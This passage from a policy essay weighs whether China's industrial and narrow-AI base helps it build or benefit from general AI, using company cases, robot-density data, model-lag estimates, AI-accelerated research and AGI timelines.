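| Meituan | From deliveries and other services | Bought with company money | Partly from a start-up it acquired | Knowledge of customer requests, useful for tests |
| MiniMax | From investors | Bought or rented with investors' money | Founders from face recognition | None known |
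| Preferred Networks | Partly from Toyota and Fanuc | Includes its own design | From industrial machine learning | No known use of factory records |

The examples show that companies can move from narrow to general AI, but not how often they do. DeepSeek and MiniMax are well known because they succeeded, while thousands of other companies used machine learning and never trained a large general model. Companies can also build general AI without starting in narrow AI. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic began with an industrial business.

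Amazon is harder to classify. It has the largest known fleet of warehouse robots, the largest AI budget in Fitzgerald's list and its own general models, called Nova. But more than half of its operating profit in 2024 came from cloud computing, and it has invested at least $8 billion in Anthropic. Amazon would have had less reason to invest in another developer of general models if running a million robots gave it a large advantage in building them.

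### Face recognition

Few companies anywhere had a stronger position in narrow AI in the late 2010s than SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. They were among China's most valuable AI start-ups and had government contracts, large collections of images and some of the country's best computer vision researchers.

None of the four is on Luong's list of leading Chinese developers of open models, which consists of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. SenseTime tried to change direction by building a large computing centre in Shanghai and launching its own general models in 2023. By 2024 generative AI provided more than 60 percent of its revenue, but the company still lost 4.3 billion yuan that year on revenue of 3.8 billion.

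The data may have been the wrong kind. A model can learn to tell people apart from millions of images of faces, but those images contain no explanations, arguments or computer code. The companies also did a lot of custom work for local governments, which takes engineers' time and produces systems that are hard to sell elsewhere.

In 2019 the United States put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on a trade blacklist because of their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities, and it added CloudWalk in 2020. The listing made American technology harder for the companies to buy and put off some investors. We cannot tell how they would have done without it, which weakens their record as evidence against the industrial argument.

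### What government data did for these companies

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) provides better evidence on the value of the data. It covers Chinese face-recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. The contracts often gave a company access to surveillance video, and the company could reuse what it learned in commercial products. For example, software that recognises a suspect in a crowd can be adapted to recognise an employee at an office door.

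A contract also brings money and a reputation, so the researchers compared only companies that had won one. They compared those with contracts from camera-rich agencies to those with contracts from camera-poor ones, using the number of surveillance cameras to estimate how much video each agency could offer. To measure output, they counted the software products that each company registered with the government and sorted them into commercial and government uses.

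Places with many cameras may also be richer or have better engineers. To account for this, the researchers used triple differences, a method that subtracts the difference between the same places after contracts with other public bodies. Suppose companies release five more commercial products after a police contract in a camera-rich city and three more after one in a camera-poor city, a difference of two. If the difference for contracts with other public bodies is half a product, the estimated effect of the video is one and a half products.

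In the study, companies with data-rich contracts went on to produce significantly and substantially more commercial AI software than companies with data-poor contracts. They also produced more software for storing and moving data, which suggests they were handling more of it.

This strongly supports premise 2, since data from one use gave the companies something valuable for another. It is probably the best evidence that data collected in real operations can help a country's AI industry. The study also shows how a government can get around rivals' refusal to share data, because the state owned the cameras and chose who received the video.

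But the benefit went to similar products. A model can use much the same features to recognise faces from a police camera and an office door camera. The study did not test whether the video improved translation, programming or reasoning, and the contracts it covers predate ChatGPT. The number of registered products is also a weak measure of how good each one was.

The industrial equivalent would be a maker of inspection systems that used pictures of car parts to develop a product for aircraft parts. The companies in the study might well have succeeded at that. But the later record of the face-recognition industry suggests that moving from such products to a leading general model takes other things, above all text, code and compute.

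### General Electric's data platform

General Electric (GE) tried to turn industrial data into a software business before large language models existed. Its Predix platform collected readings from machines such as jet engines, gas turbines and locomotives, and used them to predict faults and save fuel. GE had built many of these machines and serviced them for decades, so it had long records and engineers who understood them. It aimed to become one of the world's ten largest software companies by 2020.

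GE invested billions of dollars but fell far short of its goal. It first planned to run Predix in its own data centres, then handed most of that work to Amazon and Microsoft, which could do it more cheaply. Older machines were hard to connect because they recorded data in different formats. Much of GE Digital's early business came from other parts of GE. In 2018 GE announced plans to separate its digital business, which by then had annual revenue of about $1.2 billion.

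Predix is a useful test of premise 2 because GE had the kind of data that supporters of the industrial argument consider valuable. GE could use it to predict faults, but could not easily turn a model of one turbine's wear into a product for a food factory. Amazon and Microsoft had few industrial records but large data centres, and they ended up selling GE the computing it needed.

GE's case is a weaker test of premise 3, because GE was in financial trouble for unrelated reasons and never tried to build a general model. A similar company starting today could give an AI agent its manuals and repair notes as well as its sensor readings, which was hardly possible in 2015. Even so, having the machines did not protect GE from companies with better computing and software.

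### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast of 2018

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, made an early version of the argument that deployment would decide who led in AI. He believed that the main scientific breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened, and that the remaining work was to apply it. That would need plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government. Lee argued that once a company had enough computing power and good enough engineers, extra data would matter more than a few brilliant researchers, and he expected this to favour China.

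Lee divided AI into four areas and gave each country a share of the capability in each:

| Area | US–China balance in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI, such as recommendations | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI, such as lending and diagnosis | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI, such as face recognition | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI, such as robots and driverless cars | 90–10 | 50–50 |

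These numbers were Lee's judgements, so nobody can check them exactly. Some of the forecast looks reasonable. TikTok's recommendations became a model for American competitors, and Chinese companies became very strong in face recognition, drones and electric cars. The United States did better in driverless cars than Lee expected, at least according to Chan, who describes Waymo and Tesla as widely regarded as global leaders.

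The larger problem is that the table has no row for general models. By 2023, the year the table forecast, ChatGPT had made them the most important area of AI, and American companies were ahead. They had trained their models mostly on public text, which anyone could collect without running a business in the physical world. For these models, the data advantage that Lee expected China to gain from mobile payments, deliveries and other services mattered much less than chips and research.

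Lee wrote that another breakthrough as important as deep learning could shift the balance back towards the United States, where most of the leading researchers worked, but he considered such breakthroughs rare and hard to predict. His start-up, 01.AI, later trained general models. In early 2025 it stopped pursuing the largest ones and concentrated on smaller models and business applications.

Huang Ping, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gave a similar account of these years in a September 2025 article, published in translation by Sinification as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. Huang writes that Chinese companies used American chips and software in the 2010s to build applications for finance and online shopping. Between 2020 and 2023, China brought AI into industry faster, while the United States concentrated on computing power and general models.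 Huang finds that by 2025 Chinese models had reached the same generation as American ones, but the United States still had a clear overall lead in general models.

Huang concludes that China is good at improving and spreading technologies but weaker at inventing them, and that the government should create demand for applications instead of spending heavily on basic research. If that is right, China could deploy AI widely and still be at a lasting disadvantage in building AGI. Huang's explanation, that Chinese culture values useful knowledge more than knowledge for its own sake, is hard to test, and a lack of chips and money could produce the same pattern. Huang also credits DeepSeek with important inventions in model design, so the distinction between inventing and applying is not clear-cut.

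### Robots and AI models in five countries

If industrial automation gave countries a large advantage in general AI, the most automated countries should also produce many important models. A common measure of automation is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table below compares robot density in 2023, from the International Federation of Robotics, with the number of notable AI models in 2024, from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The model counts use data from Epoch AI, which selects models for reasons such as technical progress, wide use or frequent citation.

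| Country | Robot density, 2023 | Notable AI models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1 |
| China | 470 | 15 |
| Germany | 429 | 0 |
| Japan | 419 | 0 |
| United States | 295 | 40 |

South Korea had more than three times the robot density of the United States but produced only one notable AI model, compared with 40 from the United States. That model, EXAONE 3.5, slightly supports the argument that industrial AI gives a lead in general AI, because it came from LG, a group that makes appliances, batteries and chemicals. In Germany, the engineering company Bosch helped lead a 2023 investment round of more than $500 million for Aleph Alpha, a developer of general models. Within a year, Aleph Alpha had shifted from competing with the largest models to making software for businesses and governments. Industrial companies in both countries invested in general AI, but much less than American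 technology companies did.

The table shows that high robot density is not enough to produce leading models, since South Korea has it but doesn't have them. It isn't necessary either, because the United States has leading models without it. A weaker form of the industrial argument could still be true, in which robots help but other advantages matter more.

Five countries are far too few to detect such an effect, because a single country can change the conclusion. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). For this table it is about −0.15, which suggests almost no relationship. Without the United States, it rises to 0.74, which looks like a strong positive relationship.

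Even a strong correlation would prove little, because with five countries only a perfect match between rankings would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. There are 120 ways to order five countries, and two of them match a given ordering perfectly, either forwards or backwards, so a perfect match would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time. Allowing a single swap between neighbours raises the chance to 8.3 percent.

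The countries also differ in other ways. The United States has far more venture capital, attracts researchers from abroad and benefits from the large amount of English text on the internet. China has a very large home market, but export controls limit its access to chips. Robot density depends on things unrelated to AI, such as wages, labor shortages and the size of the car industry. A strong manufacturing sector could even slow general AI by attracting engineers and investment that might otherwise go into software.

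Robot density and simple robot counts are both poor measures of how much narrow AI a country uses. Density also doesn't reflect a country's size. China has by far the most factory robots, so it would rank first if total data mattered more than robots per worker.

Regions within a country share a language, a government and export rules, so comparing them would avoid some of these problems. China's best-known AI labs are in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, not in factory cities such as Dongguan or Foshan. American labs are mostly around San Francisco, far from the car plants of Michigan. This is only weak evidence against the idea that being close to factories helps, because new labs tend to locate near universities and investors and can use data from distant factories.

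### How far Chinese models are behind

The most direct measure of a lead in building general AI is the gap between the best American and Chinese models. In April 2026, Chan told Congress that China's best models lagged the American frontier "by several months or more". Epoch AI calculated that the lag had averaged about seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. But in September, Everlyn and colleagues described China as being at the frontier, citing the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. These descriptions are compatible if being at the frontier includes being a few months behind the leader.

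This is a small gap for an industry that invests about a fifth as much. Chan explains it without mentioning factory data. Chinese labs designed models that use only part of their parameters for each token, and found ways to store numbers with less precision. Some labs also used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan also lists smuggled chips and computing rented overseas as likely causes.

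Distillation and published research also make a follower's progress cheaper than a leader's. A lab that stays seven months behind for a fifth of the cost might not be able to take the lead by spending a little more, because it would then have nobody to copy. The gap covers only released models, and labs in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

Recent American restrictions may lengthen the lag. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing access could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

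Less frequent releases would increase a lab's average lag. Suppose each new model from a Chinese lab matches the best American model of seven months before, and the frontier advances steadily. If the lab releases a model every six months, its newest model is between 7 and 13 months behind, or 10 on average. If it releases one a year, its newest model is between 7 and 19 months behind, or 13 on average. The gap between the two countries would grow by less if several Chinese labs released models at different times, but by more if slower access to chips also made each new model weaker.

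Tencent may move up to half its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting some of their spending. None of the remedies Chinese companies are now considering involves factory data. Stan reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's report on AI financing, expects money to be a more decisive limit than chips in the long run.

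## The case for building general AI first

Wright expects money to end up limiting Chinese labs more than chips do. If so, spending on factory AI, such as inspection cameras, leaves less money for training clusters. People who would build general AI first think this opportunity cost is high. In their view, general models may soon do the narrow jobs better, and these models already help build their successors. Industrial advantages may then arrive too late to matter, which would make premise 5 false.

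### What narrow AI takes away from general AI

Small models take very few chips away from frontier labs, so China can deploy them while it also pursues AGI. Suppose 100,000 Chinese factories each used one data-centre chip for 100 hours to finetune an inspection model. Together they would need 10 million chip-hours, or 0.7 percent of the 1.4 billion that customers of China's AI computing centres used in 2025. Afterwards the models would run on modest computers in the factories.

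Factory agents that run in large data centres compete with AI labs for chips. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion with Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis. The two speakers expect Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because the labs earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. They also expect labs to move chips from serving customers to training as AI gets closer to improving itself. A manufacturer that relies on rented agents might then find them scarce or expensive.

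Money is harder to assess, because spending on narrow AI has an opportunity cost for general AI only if the same person or body could have funded general AI instead. A television maker that decides against a $100,000 camera system will probably buy another machine or pay a dividend, not fund a general AI developer such as DeepSeek. Governments, investors and groups such as Alibaba or LG do choose between narrow and general AI, but their budgets can grow. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, and generative AI led the increase. Most of the added money must have come from outside existing AI budgets.

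Narrow AI probably holds back general AI most by taking skilled people, because more money can't double their number in a year. China's face-recognition companies put many engineers on custom work for local governments just before general models took off. But most industrial AI staff install cameras, clean data and persuade production managers to trust the results, and few could run a training cluster. Narrow and general AI projects therefore compete mainly for a small group of strong machine-learning researchers.

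### The bitter lesson

A different objection is that narrow systems become obsolete. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use more and more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers who want quick results build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, until a general method that once cost too much overtakes the specialised one. If the price of computation halves every two years, a method that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in about 13 years.

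In chess, for example, most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Sutton describes similar reversals in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The chess example also shows the limits of Sutton's lesson, which is about general methods. A general method can produce a very narrow system, and the winning machine could only play chess. A neural network that learns to find scratches from a million pictures fits the lesson well, unlike an inspection program with hand-written rules about the colour and shape of each scratch. The lesson therefore counts more against Goldberg's proposal to start robots off with conventional engineering than against factory AI in general. Goldberg could answer that the engineering is only a first step.

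The economist Brad DeLong accepts the record but suggests, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), that the next task is to find where the lesson stops applying and design tools for the problems beyond that point. Parts of manufacturing may be among them. A chess program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, but a manufacturer testing a higher oven temperature has to risk a batch of real parts.

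### When a general model can do the narrow job

Within months, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the public tests they shared, and general models could similarly overtake custom inspection models. If a production line makes 2 million parts a year and using a general model to examine a picture of each part costs half a cent, inspection costs $10,000 a year. If the line runs for 6,000 hours a year, a part passes about every eleven seconds, which leaves time to send the picture to a data centre and get a result back. On these assumptions, a factory could use a general model instead of a custom one.

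That delay would be too long for a bottling line that fills ten bottles a second, or for software that steers hundreds of warehouse robots. In Amazon's tests, a model with only 97 million parameters, trained on Amazon's own records, made the best forecasts of robot traffic. Narrow models will probably stay in use longest in jobs like these, where speed matters and the data are unlike anything on the internet.

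General models can reduce the value of an early start in narrow AI by making narrow models cheaper to build. An AI agent that can write software can also label pictures, finetune a small model and test it. If that cuts the work from six months to a week, a factory that started five years ago will have had five years of savings, but a competitor can have a comparable model a week from now. The competitor will still lack the factory's old pictures of rare faults.

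General models also have a weakness that makes experience in particular workplaces more valuable. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. A new inspector learns within weeks that marks from one machine wipe off, but someone may have to write this down for a general model or retrain it.

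### Why success can delay a switch

Experience with an old technology can become a disadvantage when a new one appears. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) presents an economic model of how a leading country loses its position this way. In the model, workers in each country become more productive as their industry gains experience, but the experience applies to only one technology. When a new technology arrives that will eventually be better, it at first looks worse to the leader, whose workers are very good at using the old one. A country with little experience gives up less by switching, and its lower wages let it sell at a competitive price while it learns.

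The newcomer can undercut the leader if

w_F / B < w_L / A

where w_F and w_L are wages in the following and leading countries, B is output per worker with the new technology when nobody has experience of it, and A is the leader's output per worker with the old one. Suppose A is 100 and B is 60. The follower can enter the market if its wages are less than 60 percent of the leader's. For the leader, a switch would raise labour costs per unit by two thirds, so it stays with the old technology. If experience later raises the new technology's output to 150, the follower has lower costs even after its wages catch up.

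It is reasonable for each company in the leading country to delay switching to a new technology. What one company learns benefits the whole national industry, so a company that switched early would bear the early losses while its domestic competitors shared the benefits. A government or a very large company might accept those losses, provided it could tell which new technology would succeed.

China and the United States do not fit these roles neatly, since China has both the larger manufacturing base and the lower wages. But the model still applies to individual factories, which differ in what they give up by switching to general AI. Suppose a factory's narrow AI system catches 99 percent of faults, while a general model catches 95 percent now and will catch 99.5 percent after a year of use. The factory has good reason to wait. A new factory that would otherwise rely on human inspectors who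 catch 90 percent can start with the general model at once. If China has many more factories with effective narrow systems, its success with narrow AI could slow its move to general AI.

The model also applies only if experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one. That is doubtful for AI, because the pictures a factory collected for its old system can help train or test the new one. A factory can also try a general AI model on one production line while the others run as before, which costs less than replacing machines did for a nineteenth-century textile mill.

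### What remains useful after the switch

Whether an old system becomes a burden depends on how much of its cost went into parts that a new model can use. Cameras, networks and correctly labelled pictures can outlast several models, but hand-written rules and software tied to one supplier's model usually cannot. Suppose two factories each spent 100 on inspection. One put 70 into cameras, wiring and labelled pictures, so it loses at most 30 when it changes models. The other bought a closed system and put 70 into custom software, so it loses much more.

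Labelled pictures make it easier to replace an old inspection system with a general model. A factory with 5,000 pictures of known faults can run the general model on them and find out within days whether it misses fewer faults than the old system. Without such a test, managers have to trust the supplier or risk shipping faulty parts. The pictures are much less useful for this if the product or the camera changes.

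When deciding whether to replace an old system, a factory should compare only future costs, because it cannot recover the money already spent. If the old system costs 20 a year to run and a new one would cost 60 to install and 5 a year to run, the new one saves 15 a year and recovers its installation cost in four years. When models improve quickly, the factory may expect something better within two years and decide to wait. It loses less by waiting if it has wiring and data in place, because it can use them with whichever model it chooses later.

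### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest rival to the factory feedback loop is a loop in which AI helps develop better AI. It avoids the main uncertainty in premise 3, which is whether records from pumps would improve a model at unrelated work. When AI improves the software that trains AI, the next general model benefits directly.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share was under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even an exact share would not show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. The real effect could be larger,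 since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check Claude's work.

Claude's research decisions have also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choices were as good as the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

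METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, tried to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models overall. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

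To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because better algorithms get more out of it. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

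rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × X)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of research progress takes nine times as much research work. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

The formula also shows why computing power remains important. If L has already risen tenfold, doubling the rate again with the same X would require a fortyfold rise in L. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, likewise argues that although AI can write and debug an experiment in hours, testing the idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, however, that METR saw no bottleneck that would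 stop progress from accelerating further. If a bottleneck does appear, cheap power and large clusters would be worth more to a country than large numbers of inspection models.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the lab's whole AI research process, although AI had automated parts of it. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

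Both statements could be true. The October report covered the first of the four versions, and AI can contribute a lot to a new model without making the whole process significantly faster. Kavukcuoglu also had a product to promote. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

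Even if the field moved only 1.4 times as fast as before, an industrial advantage that arrived late would be less useful. The field would make ten years' worth of its former progress in about seven years, or in a little over five if it moved 1.9 times as fast. Factories would not speed up to match, because workers would still have to install equipment and rearrange production lines.

### How the date of AGI changes the answer

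Forecasts of when this will lead to AGI differ by a decade or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel thinks automated research will then fit so much progress into a year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid self-improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50 percent.

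Patel and Erdil forecast slightly different things. AI could match every expert some years before it automates all work, especially physical work, so this difference may explain part of the gap between 2030 and 2040. The two dates are still useful for testing premise 5.

A hypothetical national programme for factory AI starts in 2027, loses 10 units a year for three years, breaks even in the fourth and gains 10 units a year from then on. The early losses follow the J-curve in the American data, but their three-year duration is an assumption.

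| AGI arrives at the end of | Total gain or loss by then |
|---|---|
| 2028 | −20 |
| 2030 | −30 |
| 2035 | +20 |
| 2040 | +70 |

If Patel is right, the programme takes money away from general AI for as long as that money could affect who builds AGI first. By Erdil's median date, it would have paid back its cost and earned more than twice that amount on top.

A government that does not know when AGI will arrive could weigh the outcomes by their probability. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of either 2028 or 2040. The programme gains 52 on average if the early date has a 20 percent chance, and 25 if it has a 50 percent chance. But all of the gain comes from the case where AGI arrives in 2040. The programme makes the government more likely to lose a race that ends in 2028, which may be its main fear.

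This calculation applies only to new investment. China's 2 million factory robots, the networks that connect them and Amazon's warehouse records already exist, so they would be available even if the earliest forecasts of general AI proved right. Premise 5 therefore holds for these assets, but it remains doubtful whether they help to build general AI at all.

The forecasts are uncertain, and better measurements may not settle them soon. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. A country that waits for proof that AGI is close could therefore change its plans too late, but assuming that AGI is close could lead it to neglect its factories for fifteen years.

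### General ability from many narrow services

The choice between narrow and general AI would be less sharp if general AI could grow out of narrow systems. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that people develop AI to provide particular services, such as translating a document or designing a part. In his account, a large enough collection of services could do everything people expect of AGI, without any single system having general abilities and goals of its own. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could extend itself to tasks nobody had planned for.

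If general AI is a collection of services, the most important one is automated AI research, because it develops the others. A country with thousands of industrial systems would already own many of these services, but it could have excellent systems for inspection, routing and forecasting and still lack automated AI research. A rival that had it could quickly produce the industrial systems it was missing, provided it could get the data and test them on real machines.

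Since 2019, developers have made single models far more general than Drexler's picture suggests they needed to be. Yet many products now combine a general model with specialised tools. In one robot system, for example, GPT-6 Astra planned each task and separate software controlled the movements. Industrial systems combined with a general model in this way make it more useful but not more intelligent. The owners of those industrial systems would benefit from AGI, but would not necessarily develop it first.

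### Narrow AI while AGI waits

Some people favour narrow AI because they do not want anyone to build AGI soon. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would let companies keep developing powerful tools for science, medicine and industry, but would stop them from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. His proposals include capping the training of any model at 10^27 operations. That is twice the computation used to train Grok 4 and nearly 70 times that used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the cap would not affect a factory's inspection model.

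A delay of this kind would make industrial AI more valuable. In the table above, moving AGI from 2030 to 2040 turns a loss of 30 into a gain of 70. But the delay has to apply to all the leading developers, because if one country stopped and the others continued, it would save money in its factories while someone else built AGI. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

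Aguirre's proposal is also hard to combine with the industrial argument, because the proposal works best if narrow AI brings money and better products without bringing AGI much closer. If the industrial argument were right, a country could obey the limit on training while using narrow AI in its factories to prepare for the end of the limit, and its rivals would have less reason to trust the agreement.

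## Whether an industrial base decides who gains from AGI

A country that did not build AGI first could still gain the most from it, because factories, power stations and suppliers may matter far more once people want to use AGI to make things. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The owner of an AGI would have to apply it to valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might sometimes be unworkable.

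### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the main historical argument for prioritizing the use of technology over its invention. Ding argues that economic leadership went to countries that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, even when rivals dominated the newest industries. General-purpose technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions.

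*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's book and its main cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanical and civil engineers, and trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across more industries and overtook Britain. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

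Ding uses the Soviet Union to warn against judging a country by its inventions. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), by 1970 the Soviet Union was spending a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and it produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. One comparison of several countries in nine areas of technology ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them.

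Ding's theory only partly supports the industrial argument. It implies that a country can gain most from AGI without inventing it, but in Ding's cases the deciding asset was a broad supply of engineers, and Japan did not overtake the United States in the 1980s despite its excellent factories. Drezner objects that the theory works better in hindsight, because it offers no way to identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AGI can do an engineer's job, a shortage of engineers would no longer hold a country back, and machines might become the scarcer asset.

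### Whether China still lags in adoption

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) applied this theory to China and found that it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information and communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2020–21 it had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding treats having one such researcher as the minimum standard for training average AI engineers. Ding also cites regulatory obstacles in *China's AI Implementation Gap*.

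Part of this evidence is out of date. Ding counted industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese companies had been slow to adopt, but by 2023 China had more robots per manufacturing employee than the United States. For AI itself, CSIS collects three surveys that disagree:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
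| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even in the survey most favourable to China, American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. Microsoft later estimated the American lead at 12 percentage points for the second half of 2025, up from 10.9. But because China has far more people, the November figures imply about 150 million users there and 58 million in the United States.

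Reports from 2026 are just as mixed. In February, The Wire China (2026) described AI adoption in China as significantly lower than in the United States and other major markets. Manila Bulletin's *The rapid embrace of AI in China, its biggest testing ground* (2026) describes engineers in Beijing and Shenzhen helping crowds install the AI agent OpenClaw on their laptops in March. Both accounts may be right, since adoption can rise quickly from a low level. Neither account covers factories in much detail. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* reports that mature industrial robots have had a bigger economic effect there than humanoids.

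In a South China Morning Post interview, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" in which economies absorb AI over decades. On that timescale, China could fix most of the weaknesses he found, but it would have much less time if AGI arrived by 2030 and spread quickly.

### When industry and AI need each other

The German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* puts the United States ahead in language models and China ahead in the industrial foundations of AI that acts in the physical world. It expects a lasting advantage for whichever country combines the two. How much each contributes depends on whether they are complements, like a lathe and its operator, or substitutes, like two brands of lathe. A simple production formula shows the difference:

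Y = (½K^r + ½A^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is industrial capacity and A is AI ability. The number r measures how easily K and A can replace each other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the lower r is, the more each depends on the other. Suppose country X has better AI (K = 1, A = 10) and country Y has more industry (K = 5, A = 5). The table shows each country's output and what X would produce if it doubled either input.

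| r | Country X | Country Y | X with twice the AI | X with twice the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 6 |

At r = −1, AI can design a better gearbox in an hour, but no milling machine is free to make it for weeks. Improving the AI further hardly raises output, while adding a second machine nearly doubles it. At r = 0.5, AI can make up for some missing machines by scheduling jobs better, reducing rejects and redesigning the gearbox to need less milling. At r = 1, a unit of AI can replace a unit of machinery no matter how few machines are left, which is absurd for making gearboxes but reasonable for a company that can sell engineering designs instead.

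In this example, X overtakes Y only when r is above about 0.78, so the side with more industry stays ahead unless AI is a very good substitute for industry. The result depends on the starting numbers, which give Y half of X's AI ability, a high estimate if X refuses to share. The formula also keeps K fixed, although AGI might be able to build more factories.

### The industrial explosion

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AGI could multiply physical production in three stages. Both authors work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

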